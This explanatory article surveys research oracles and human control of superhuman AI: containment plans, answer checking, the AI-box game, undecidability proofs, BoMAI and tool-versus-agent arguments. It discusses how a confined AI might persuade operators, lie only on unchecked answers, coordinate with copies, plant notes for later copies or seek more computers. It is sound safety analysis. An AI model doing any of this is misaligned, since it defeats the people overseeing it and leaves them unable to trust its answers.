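# Research oracles and human control of AI that outperforms human scientists

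## What a research oracle is and what directing one requires

A research oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) that does science better than human scientists and affects the world only by answering people's questions. The term is a working label for one kind of "oracle AI", an older name for any AI designed to affect the world only through its answers. The appeal is that people would get the AI's scientific results while still choosing the questions and deciding what to do with the answers. Whether they could keep control of those decisions depends partly on how the system works inside and partly on the institutions around it.

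The problem goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A writer at Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote the passage often drop this condition.

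Good's condition is hard to meet because people who cannot yet control a machine have no particular reason to trust its answers about how to control it. An oracle is meant to get around this problem. If the machine can only answer questions, people can take their time over each answer, ask again, or discard it. They still have the most reason to doubt its advice about its own control, but a bad answer is mostly harmless until somebody follows it.

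Three years earlier, Good had already pictured the machine as an answerer of questions. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote of "futuristic oracles" that would take on the hardest problems in science while human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He wanted there to be only one, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He also expected such machines to make useful political suggestions, and joked that these would work if they were sensible and came from impressive, status-acquiring boxes. United Nations control would settle who owns the oracle, but the officials in charge would still need a way to tell a sound answer from one that only seemed sound because the machine was impressive.

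### Four kinds of system and one request

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished oracles from genies, sovereigns and tools. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, credits him with the name "oracle AI", though Good's essay used the word "oracle" half a century earlier. To see how the four differ, suppose a national cancer institute requests a treatment for pancreatic cancer.

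An oracle answers questions. The institute asks which compound would most lengthen patients' lives, and the oracle returns a structure, a way to make it and a list of expected effects. Nothing more happens until a person acts. A genie, by contrast, carries out a command and then waits for the next one. If it were told to develop a treatment, it would order the reagents, run the laboratory robots, arrange a trial with hospitals and deliver a drug.

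A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, such as reducing deaths from disease, and acts on it without waiting for instructions. It might start work on pancreatic cancer, or drop that work in favour of malaria, before the institute knew. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is a system not designed to pursue goals. In practice, it computes and displays options for a person to act on. For example, a chemist enters a target protein, reads a ranked list of compounds, changes a setting and runs the program again.

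Genies and sovereigns are agents, meaning systems that choose actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. An oracle might also contain an agent, one that can act only by giving answers. The chemist might not be able to tell such an oracle from a tool.

The kind of question people ask an oracle also matters. LessWrong contributors describe a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser that separates a predictor, which gives probabilities for future data, from a question-answerer and from an advisor, which tells people what they ought to do. An advisor's advice is good only if the system has people's values right, which the contributors consider no easier than building an AI that could safely act by itself. If the institute asks what it should fund for the next ten years and then funds exactly that, almost the only difference between its oracle and a sovereign is that people formally approve the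 decisions.

### Four powers that can come apart

People direct a research oracle only if they can set the question, judge whether the answer is right, decide what to do with it, and stop or replace the system. Being able to do one of these does not guarantee that they can do the next.

Suppose the institute asks its question and gets back a compound, along with an account of tumour biology that no biologist can follow. The institute chose the question but has lost much of its ability to judge the answer. A clinical trial restores some of that ability, because it measures whether patients live longer even if nobody understands the reasoning behind the drug. But the trial will miss harms that appear fifteen years after the last dose, or that affect only patients unlike those who enrolled.

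How much judgment people lose also depends on how far the oracle's abilities exceed theirs. Good's machine surpasses any one person, so a thousand specialists might still be able to check its work together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher threshold for superintelligence, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. Adding more people to a review committee would not help much with such a system.

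Suppose the trial shows everyone, including the health ministry, that the drug works. The ministry still decides almost nothing about it, because the company that owns the oracle also owns the patent and sets the price, and a rival that asked the same question is already selling a copy abroad.

People can also lose the power to set the question, and this loss is harder to notice. An institute that vets every treatment may still let the oracle propose what to study next because its past proposals led to good results. After a decade, the committee may have approved every project without having thought of any of them. If the oracle avoided proposing work on some subject, such as its own faults, the committee could not detect this from any single project it approved.

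Stopping the system is a separate problem, because people can come to depend on it even if it doesn't resist being switched off. If hospitals adjusted each patient's dose every week using the oracle's calculations, and no doctor could do those calculations, the institute could still switch the oracle off, but patients would die.

### Where an oracle's answers come from

Today's language models, the most likely starting point for a research oracle, get their abilities from two kinds of training. In training by prediction, developers feed the model text and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and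 about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Over many texts, a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Such a model can predict text well and still be wrong about the world. For example, if most papers on a drug repeat the same mistake, the best prediction of the next paper repeats it too.

In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a person or program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Good foresaw something like this in 1962 and compared it to bringing up a baby by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. He noted that reinforcement was liable to produce decisions whose logic the designers did not fully understand. Reward has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is less useful when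 people cannot say exactly what counts as success or must wait a long time to measure it. Choosing the next line of research is one such case, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Training a system with rewards can make it misaligned, meaning that it pursues outcomes its developers and users did not intend. Suppose the institute scores answers by how convincing its reviewers find them. The most convincing answer to an easy question is usually the correct one, but on hard questions persuading the reviewers may be an easier way to score well than being correct, in which case the training favours persuasion. Unlike ordinary error, this problem gets worse with more training of the same kind.

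One concern about a misaligned oracle is that its aims might extend beyond the question to instrumental goals, which are sought because they help with almost any other goal. Staying switched on and gaining resources are examples. LessWrong contributors summarise an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that applies this concern to oracles. Few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so some process must select the correct ones. That process is in effect an optimiser with correct belief as its goal. More computing power would serve the goal, so an oracle might conclude that it could answer better by converting the matter around it into computers, which would kill everyone.

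The argument is weakest where it moves from selecting beliefs to acting on the world. A route planner picks one route out of millions but doesn't try to acquire hardware, because it searches over roads and not over ways to change its own circumstances. An oracle would plan to get more computers only if it had a model of its own situation and a habit of planning beyond the current answer. This gap may be narrower for research than for navigation, because good scientists plan over months and obtain the equipment they lack, and a system trained to match them may pick up the same habits.

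Good remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design a better successor, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. This would remove the machine's motive to refuse, but people would also give up much of their power to replace it with something else.

Much then depends on checking the oracle's answers, and the difficulty of checking varies enormously with the question. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find, if their author writes out every step. Other claims are much harder to check than to make. A chemist can propose a molecule in a minute, but testing the claim that it is safe for everyone over a lifetime may take decades and thousands of patients. No finite number of successes would quite establish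 that claim, though one failure would refute it. An oracle could therefore be easy to supervise in number theory and very hard to supervise in medicine, even if it is equally honest in both.

### How good a researcher AI is in December 2026

AI already does some research better than people do. Among recent results, Genewein and colleagues list an AI system's proposed proof of an open mathematical conjecture, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, written so that a computer can check it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides a broader measure. It grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the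 tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the person's. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In early 2025 the horizon of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, at five hours and twenty minutes, with an uncertainty range from under three hours to about twelve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) switched to a new set of much longer tasks. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news outlet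 The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

The long end of the scale is the least certain because most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal reported. But the trend is steep enough that if those estimates were off by a factor of two, the dates would shift by less than four months.

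Performance varies widely between fields and between kinds of work within a field. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Within AI research, OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

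Models also seem to handle shorter tasks in everyday work than in tests. The investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal describes, used internal company data to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap probably arises because METR staff choose self-contained tasks with clear instructions, whereas a company's employees hand over work that depends on past conversations and familiarity with the code base. METR staff also found that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of having a program score it.

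For now, this unevenness helps people keep the power to decide what gets studied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Models remain weak at judgments such as what to study, so a company loses little by leaving them to people. But the models are improving. A year ago METR's researchers rated the models' test designs "clearly below the bar"; they now rate those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Once models choose better than the staff do, a company will have to accept worse choices if it wants people to keep making them.

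## The confined question-answerer proposed in 2012

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at Oxford, gives the most detailed early plan for using an oracle safely. They assumed that the machine might be far more intelligent than its users and that nobody could be sure of its goals, and asked how useful it could still be. In their plan, the oracle runs on one isolated computer. An operator types in a question, the oracle returns an answer, and the operator resets the machine to its state before the question.

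The paper considers three kinds of safeguard: limits on what the oracle can do (capability control), attempts to shape its goals (motivational control), and checks on its answers. It finds weaknesses in all of them and concludes that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

### Capability control

The simplest safeguard is physical confinement. The builders give the oracle no network connection and no machinery to operate, and they shield the room against radio signals. The main attraction of these measures is that they work whatever the oracle's goals are. But builders can block only the channels they know about. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an automated trial-and-error search to design a circuit that would oscillate, and one of the successful circuits turned out to be a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The builders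 also have to let the oracle's answers out of the room, however well they seal it, because the oracle is useless without them.

Builders can narrow that last channel by permitting only a few answers, such as "yes", "no" or a number. A bare "yes" leaves little room for persuasion, but many short answers together can carry a lot of information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, and roughly 24,000 can spell out a page of text, one binary digit at a time. No careful operator would set out to extract a page this way, but research leads people to ask for more detail, as when a chemist who learns that a better compound exists wants to know which one.

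Resetting the machine after each question stops it from studying its operators or carrying a plan over from one conversation to the next. It also makes research awkward, because most answers raise further questions. To ask a follow-up, the operator has to paste the previous answer back in, including anything the oracle put there for a later copy of itself to find. The reset also doesn't erase the operator's memory, so someone who has read two hundred excellent answers will trust the next one more.

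### Motivational control

All this would matter less if the oracle had no reason to misuse its answers. Programmers could try to achieve that by giving it rules, such as never to deceive. But they would have to turn words like "deceive" and "harm" into something a machine can apply, and a very capable system may satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, an oracle could truthfully report that a compound shrank tumours in 80% of mice but omit that it also destroyed their kidneys.

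Feedback, which amounts to training by reward, avoids the need to write everything down. But the people who give it see only the oracle's behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An oracle that aims to be honest would get the same rewards as one that aims to look honest while people are watching.

A more technical idea is to make the oracle indifferent to whether anybody reads its answers. For example, its goal might assign an average value of 14 to the futures in which people read an answer and 10 to those in which they erase it unread. The designers subtract 4 from the value of every future in which people read the answer. The averages are now equal, so the oracle gains nothing by having its answer read. The designers must calculate this correction separately for each possible answer. If they always subtracted 4, the oracle could still gain by giving an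 answer that steered readers towards futures with a value of 20.

Indifference has two other weaknesses. An oracle that gains nothing from being read also has no reason to make its answers safe to read. Designers can also subtract 4 only if they can write the goal themselves. Today's language models acquire whatever goals they have through training, so there is no line of code where designers could make the correction. A later proposal, to reward an oracle only for answers that nobody reads, is meant to produce the same effect through training.

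### Checks, and what a clean record is worth

Operators can also test the oracle's reliability by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. This would expose an incompetent oracle or a careless liar, but a more careful liar could answer every test question correctly and give a false answer only when it mattered.

Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, and to treat disagreement as a warning. If two oracles each get 1% of answers wrong, independently, both will be wrong on only one question in 10,000. But if they are copies of the same system, they may make the same mistakes, in which case both will be wrong on one question in 100. Similar oracles that are dishonest might also coordinate without communicating, by each choosing the most obvious false answer, just as two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place may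 both go to the Eiffel Tower.

Checking a random sample of answers can put an upper limit on an oracle's likely error rate, but it can still miss false answers. Suppose the national cancer institute has 10,000 answers from its oracle. Its experts choose 1,000 at random, check them thoroughly and find no errors. If the oracle's error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. The institute can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. (After *n* checks without an error, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/*n*.) But 0.3% of 10,000 is 30, so there could still be about 30 false answers.

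This record is good if errors are scattered at random and mostly harmless, but much less reassuring if one false answer is enough to do the harm. If an oracle tells exactly one lie in 10,000 answers, experts who check a tenth of them have a 90% chance of missing it. They would have to check 9,500 answers to have a 95% chance of catching it.

The calculation also covers only answers that the experts could have checked. If 2,000 of the 10,000 answers concern side effects that appear decades later, all 1,000 checks come from the other 8,000, and the result would be the same even if all 2,000 were false. The institute may well have needed an oracle most for these answers, since it could have worked out many of the others itself.

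Finally, the guarantee fails if the oracle can tell which answers people will check, because it could then be accurate only on those. The institute can partly guard against this by waiting until the oracle has answered every question, then randomly choosing which of the checkable answers the experts will examine. But a system that knows a lot of science could probably still work out which questions are uncheckable.

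### Choosing and voting on the questions

Since checks work well for some questions and badly for others, Armstrong and colleagues also advised asking narrow questions whose answers people can check and that lead to actions people can reverse. "Which of these forty compounds binds most tightly to this protein?" meets all three conditions, while "How should we eliminate cancer?" meets none. A laboratory can measure the binding, and a wrong answer wastes a few weeks. Mathematics is a particularly good source of safe questions because a computer can check a proof written out in full.

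The paper also recommends publishing a list of questions in advance and asking the oracle only those that win a supermajority vote. Publication lets outsiders point out dangers that the committee has missed. The supermajority makes it harder for a few enthusiasts to push a question through.

Requiring more votes can make a committee much less likely to approve a dangerous question. If each of twelve members has a 30% chance of mistaking the question for a safe one, and they judge independently, a simple majority of seven lets it through about once in 26 times. Requiring nine votes reduces that to about once in 590. The benefit depends heavily on the members' independence. If all twelve rely on the same expert's briefing, and the expert has a 30% chance of being wrong, the question gets through 30% of the time under either rule.

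Voting strengthens people's power to set the question more than any other measure in the paper. But a committee that follows the advice will turn down many of the questions that made the oracle worth building, because the most valuable answers are often broad, hard to check or hard to undo. The committee also votes before it sees the answer, so it can approve a narrow question about a protein and the oracle can answer with a compound that is useful as a poison. A company with its own oracle does not have to hold a vote unless the law requires one.

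### Why the operators are the weakest part

Safeguards are much stronger in combination when they fail for different reasons, but nearly all the safeguards in this plan depend on the operators, who type the questions, read the answers, reset the machine and lock the room. An oracle that won them over would get past most of the safeguards at once, which is the main reason the authors considered people the weakest part of the system. Engineers can check that a wall blocks every signal they know of, but they have no similar way to check that a person would resist every argument, especially arguments from something more intelligent than the testers. The oracle could also offer operators a lot, such as wealth or a treatment for a sick child. Some operators might misuse it without being persuaded, since anyone who controls a machine that answers hard questions would be tempted to ask it how to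 get rich.

The best-known evidence on persuasion is a role-play devised by Yudkowsky, in which one person plays an AI confined to a box and another plays the gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player may use any argument, honest or not, but can't offer the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, against people who had been sure they would refuse, and both let him out. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers.

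Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A sceptical essay, *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, puts his overall success rate at about half and calls even that suspicious. It points out that prison guards seldom let prisoners go, even prisoners cleverer than they are, and expresses doubt that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours. This is a fair objection to treating the games as a measurement, but guards know roughly what prisoners are like and get nothing from them, whereas an oracle's operators need it to talk.

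The rules also limit what the games can show about a research oracle. There is only one gatekeeper, and he may not consult friends or a committee, so the games don't test the arrangement that the 2012 paper recommends. The rules also favour the gatekeeper, because the AI player wins only if he knowingly releases it. He doesn't lose by accepting a complicated blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. But the users of a research oracle accept complicated blueprints every day, and an oracle with bad intentions wouldn't need to ask for release if people were already building its designs.

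### Whether anyone could prove an oracle safe

If operators are unreliable, it would help to have a program that could determine whether an AI would do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no such program can work in every case. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

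The proof starts by assuming that a perfect harm checker exists, one that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether running it will harm people. For any program *T*, someone could write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether *T* stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm checker exists.

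To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disputes this assumption. The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers only need to know about the particular program they are working with. No general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that particular operating systems meet their specifications. A superintelligent machine could solve the problems people care about without running arbitrary programs, and its builders could design it not to run them.

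The reply is right about what the theorem covers. The original paper also defines containment strictly, as a control that blocks the machine whenever it would do harm and allows it to act in every other case. The proof doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes blocks harmless programs, such as one that rejects any program that hasn't finished after a billion steps. This sort of caution is practical for an oracle, because a mistaken rejection usually loses only one answer. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. CSER concedes that a complex program can be unpredictable in practice even when nothing in mathematics prevents people from predicting it.

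An oracle of the 2012 kind is a favourable case because it takes one question, gives one answer and then resets. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) showed why this helps in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input and always stops. If its inputs are *L* binary digits long, there are 2^*L* of them, so a computer could in principle try every one, have a judging program assess each output, and thereby determine whether the system is safe. But a question of a hundred characters takes about 800 binary digits, which gives roughly 10^240 possible inputs, far more than any computer could try.

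Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, in which the judging program checks each answer as it is produced and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy. They also warn that the guarantee no longer holds if someone puts the network in an open-ended loop, as in an AI agent that keeps calling a language model until the agent's own output indicates that it has finished. A fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee. They published a later version as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), though the title overstates what the argument shows. The whole method depends on having a program that can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody has such a program for new cancer drugs, and having one would solve much of the institute's problem.

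Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can check one fixed, finite system, although the check may take impossibly long. But he also objects that if the system can rewrite itself, no general method can determine in advance whether its next version will still be safe. Having a second, equally capable AI supervise it doesn't help, because somebody would then have to verify the supervisor.

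CSER's reply works here too, since a theorem about arbitrary changes doesn't rule out verifying a particular one. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that the impossibility no longer holds if the builders allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, and that a system that stops after each change to wait for a new check avoids acting uncertified. A confined oracle doesn't rewrite itself at all. The objection is stronger when people use the oracle's answers to build its successor, as I. J. Good hoped they would, because the successor is a new system that the old one's certificate doesn't cover.

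He also proves that any fixed schedule of finite tests can miss a dangerous system. He constructs a system that always passes because it behaves correctly on every input the tests cover and wrongly on all others, and it changes as the tests change. Building it requires knowing the test schedule beforehand. The institute's random checks have the same weakness, and drawing lots afterwards is again a partial remedy, since it gives the institute some chance of catching the system, which a fixed schedule does not.

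### A sealed agent that cares only about the present session

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead accepted that the machine inside the box might be an agent that seeks reward, and tried to arrange its situation so that power over the outside world would be worthless to it. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), consists of a mathematical description of a learner and a plan for the room it runs in.

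An operator enters the room and the door locks. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent acts only to maximise its total reward for the current session. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the session ends before the door moves, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps. The agent can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then its rewards are fixed, so a plan to take over the world could not increase them.

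The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who chooses its actions during some sessions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over a session. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent hands over sessions less and less often, because its initial uncertainty is finite, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect, but have not proved, that it will do far better than any person.

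The proof of safety has to account for two theories the agent might form about how its rewards work. The reward could be the number the operator typed, or it could be whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, including after someone tampers with it. Both theories fit the agent's observations equally well as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If the agent believed the second theory, it might try to trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that would later change the stored number.

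The solution is to make the agent prefer theories that need less memory to predict what happens during a session. A theory that needs *ℓ* units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.1, a theory that needs three extra units starts with a thousandth of the weight. Theories in which the outside world affects the current reward need more memory because they have to track that world during the session, instead of treating it as frozen until the door opens. With a small enough *β*, the agent will probably settle from some session onwards on harmless theories, in which only the room matters.

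The result depends on several assumptions. The room must let no information out, and nobody may have tampered with the computer. The agent's theories must include the true description of the world, which requires the agent to consider an astronomical number of theories, so the authors call the design "wildly intractable". Every sufficiently accurate harmful theory must also need more memory than the true one. To support this last assumption, the authors found that among better-performing game-playing programs, those for larger environments used more memory. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a programmer's choice of memory size differs greatly from an agent's choice between theories of reward.

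The guarantee is also only that the agent will probably become harmless eventually, with no date given. The authors argue informally that it would learn very early that opening the door ends the rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model trained on much of the internet would know a great deal about the outside world before its first session.

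Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly unambitious agent would earn its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not its answer was correct. They don't consider such deception a dangerous failure, because people can discover the faulty answer, learn from it and return better prepared, perhaps by asking the agent for the strongest case against its next proposal. They also consider whether the agent might threaten the operator with a disaster unless it gets a high reward, and note that the operator could defeat the threat by going outside and doing nothing.

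The argument about deception holds for answers whose faults are discovered before they do much damage. A drug that causes harm fifteen years later could reach millions of patients first, even if the agent never intended to affect anything outside the room. The design makes this harder to prevent, because the operator has to give the reward before the door opens, years before results from a clinical trial would arrive. The operator could enter those results in a later session to improve the agent's predictions, but this would not change the reward for the session that produced the drug.

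## Tool AI and the pressure to turn tools into agents

The designers of the confined oracle and of BoMAI assumed that the machine might have aims of its own, and tried to stop those aims from doing harm. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building a machine with no aims, which he called a tool. His suggestion was part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the suggestion.

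### A machine with nothing to contain

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores many routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can change a setting and get another. The scores don't depend on whether he follows the advice, so the software has no incentive to mislead him.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that share a first step, which is to calculate what action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays a summary of it, including its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the second step can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky thought they could nearly always separate the two, since practically all existing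 software could run as a tool. Even IBM's Watson, which spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

Karnofsky cited *Thinking inside the box* as a paper that assumed an oracle is an agent trapped in a box. The users of such an oracle need walls, resets and incorruptible operators because the machine might have goals they don't share. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that is an ordinary error. If Karnofsky was right, most of the safeguards in the 2012 plan would be unnecessary, and people could examine the tool's reasoning without worrying that it was meant to mislead them.

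Karnofsky expected people to object that a scientific machine has to collect data, which means acting. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more would help, displays a proposal for collecting them. People could later let it skip particular reviews, once experience had shown that this was safe. Others had told him that only a self-improving AI could become so capable, and that such an AI would have to be an agent. He replied that people could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement, after which the process would stop and leave them with a better tool. If people were going to build agents anyway in a race for power, he thought the remedy was to stop them with security measures.

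### What a search for plans can turn up

Yudkowsky replied the same year that "just make suggestions" is much harder to write as a program than to say in English. Karnofsky had sketched such a program in a discussion with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published. The program would work out what the user wants, predict the outcome of every possible action, and report the action with the best outcome. Yudkowsky counted four parts that nobody had explained how to build: one each to understand the user's wishes, predict consequences, find good plans without trying every possibility, and explain the result.

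His example for the planning part was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers spent about fifteen years proving that some positions need at least twenty moves, and another fifteen finding a program that solves every position in twenty or fewer. To improve on their work, a machine would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which is very different from scoring a list of roads.

Getting a tool to explain its recommendations is no easier. The chess computer Deep Blue chose a move by searching a tree of billions of possible continuations, too many for a person to review. A tool might name a DNA sequence for a protein that cures a cancer, and biologists could not confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as claimed. Designers would therefore want to score the explanations too, and Yudkowsky argued that any rule for doing so could go wrong. If the tool picks the report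 that leaves its reader with the most accurate expectations, it may pick one that makes itself true. In one of his examples, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the report true and ends the disease at no cost. If the tool instead picks the report that leads to the best outcome, it may pick a false one that gets people to do the right thing.

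This objection is strong against a tool that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Google Maps doesn't do that, because one routine scores the routes and another displays the highest-scoring one. A research tool could also separate scoring answers from presenting them, but its users might then get a faithful account that none of them could understand.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a tool's search for solutions could itself be dangerous. Programmers might specify only what counts as success and leave the software to find a solution. A sufficiently powerful search would also plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use the available computers. The plan might start with acquiring more computers, as in Yudkowsky's earlier argument about oracles, and with eliminating anyone who might interrupt. Such a plan would score well because it was effective,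 even if nobody had given the software a desire for power. If the software acted on the plan, disaster could come before it displayed any answer. Bostrom concluded that if agent-like behaviour was going to arise anyway, programmers might do better to build an agent openly, because they could then see more easily what determined its output.

If the software only displays its plans, someone can read them before they are carried out. The forum essay *Tools versus agents* describes a plan that begins by killing three named people, which any reader would notice. Harm would be much harder to notice in a drug plan with ten thousand steps of chemistry. The essay also warns that a tool that predicts how people will react might present only one option, so seductive that they feel compelled to take it.

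Another essay, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that a plan to have the AI carry out the work would rank near the top for almost any goal, and would usually be the best, because the AI is the most capable resource its users have. The plan might give the AI this role openly, or it might just ensure that people always follow the AI's advice. A reader objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would have no reason to propose an agent that never stops. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. Despite the title, the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. Such a tool would often advise a cancer institute to let it do more, and the advice would often be correct.

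### A drug search with and without a person in the loop

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave two reasons to expect people to follow that advice. The first is that agents are worth more to their users. People rarely want information for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a substitute. A person who has to act on every answer also slows the work, and the delay matters more as everything else gets faster.

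In a drug search at the national cancer institute, a model takes a few minutes to choose five compounds, robots take three days to make and test them, and a chemist takes two days to study the results and approve the next five. Each round lasts five days, so the institute completes 73 a year. Without the chemist, it would complete about 120. The institute might well decide that her judgment is worth the slower pace.

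The institute then buys robots that are ten times faster. With the chemist, a round now takes 2.3 days and the institute completes about 160 a year. Without her, a round would take 0.3 days and the institute could complete about 1,200. Her reviews used to reduce the number of rounds the institute could complete by 40%, and now reduce it by 87%, although she works as before.

The chemist might still be worth keeping if she catches enough mistakes, but Gwern expects that benefit to shrink too. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, people were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Chess players could see when they had begun to do more harm than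 good because every game has a result. The chemist may be preventing something that the institute doesn't measure, such as the development of a compound that would make a good poison, and her managers might learn this only after removing her.

Keeping a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee that the person is in charge. YouTube's engineers replaced a system that predicted which video someone would watch next with one trained by reward to account for the later effects of each recommendation. Gwern quotes the new system's lead researcher, who called it the site's largest single improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state". Viewers still approved each step by clicking on the video, but they didn't choose where the recommendations were leading them.

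The institute could also have the chemist approve a month's work at a time instead of every batch, with a list of permitted ingredients, a limit of 500 compounds and a rule to stop if anything unexpectedly toxic appears. At two days per review, this would allow more than 1,100 rounds a year, nearly as many as with no chemist. Karnofsky's suggestion of gradually dropping reviews leads to much the same arrangement. But a system that chooses and runs a month of experiments is an agent, even under tight limits, and the chemist now has to foresee problems that she could previously spot as they arose.

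Human decisions slow the work proportionally much less at the points where the most is at stake. If the trial in patients lasts six years, a month of discussion beforehand adds about 1.4% to the wait, so the institute loses very little time by having people decide which compound enters the trial. But those people will have difficulty justifying their decision when the evidence comes from a thousand rounds of experiments that nobody followed.

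### Whether agents are also better scientists

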